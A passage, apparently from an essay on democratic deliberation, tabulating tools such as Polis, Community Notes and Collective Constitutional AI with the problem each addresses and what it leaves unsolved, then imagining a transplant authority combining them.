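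|---|---|---|
| Polis | A majority can outvote a minority that votes as a bloc | Nobody has to give or answer a reason |
| Community Notes | One political camp can decide alone | It overlooks other kinds of disagreement |
| Collective Constitutional AI | A company chooses a model's values by itself | The company decides what to do with the result |
| Moral graph | Votes ignore what people care about and why | A model words the values, and their holders cannot reply |
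| Generative social choice | A single statement shuts out those who reject it | Somebody still has to choose a rule |
| AI-guided reflection | AI mediation replaces conversation between people | Listeners may still discount speakers of low standing |
| Agonistic interfaces | Talk of consensus hides conflict | Seeing a conflict does not change who has power |

A transplant authority could combine several of these tools. It might use a proportional list of statements to set the agenda for a hearing, offer the chatbot to everyone who planned to speak, and then publish the disagreements that remained. The man of 60 could put his question to the surgeon in person at the hearing. The committee would still have to choose a rule, probably by a vote, and the vote might go against him after he had heard her answer.
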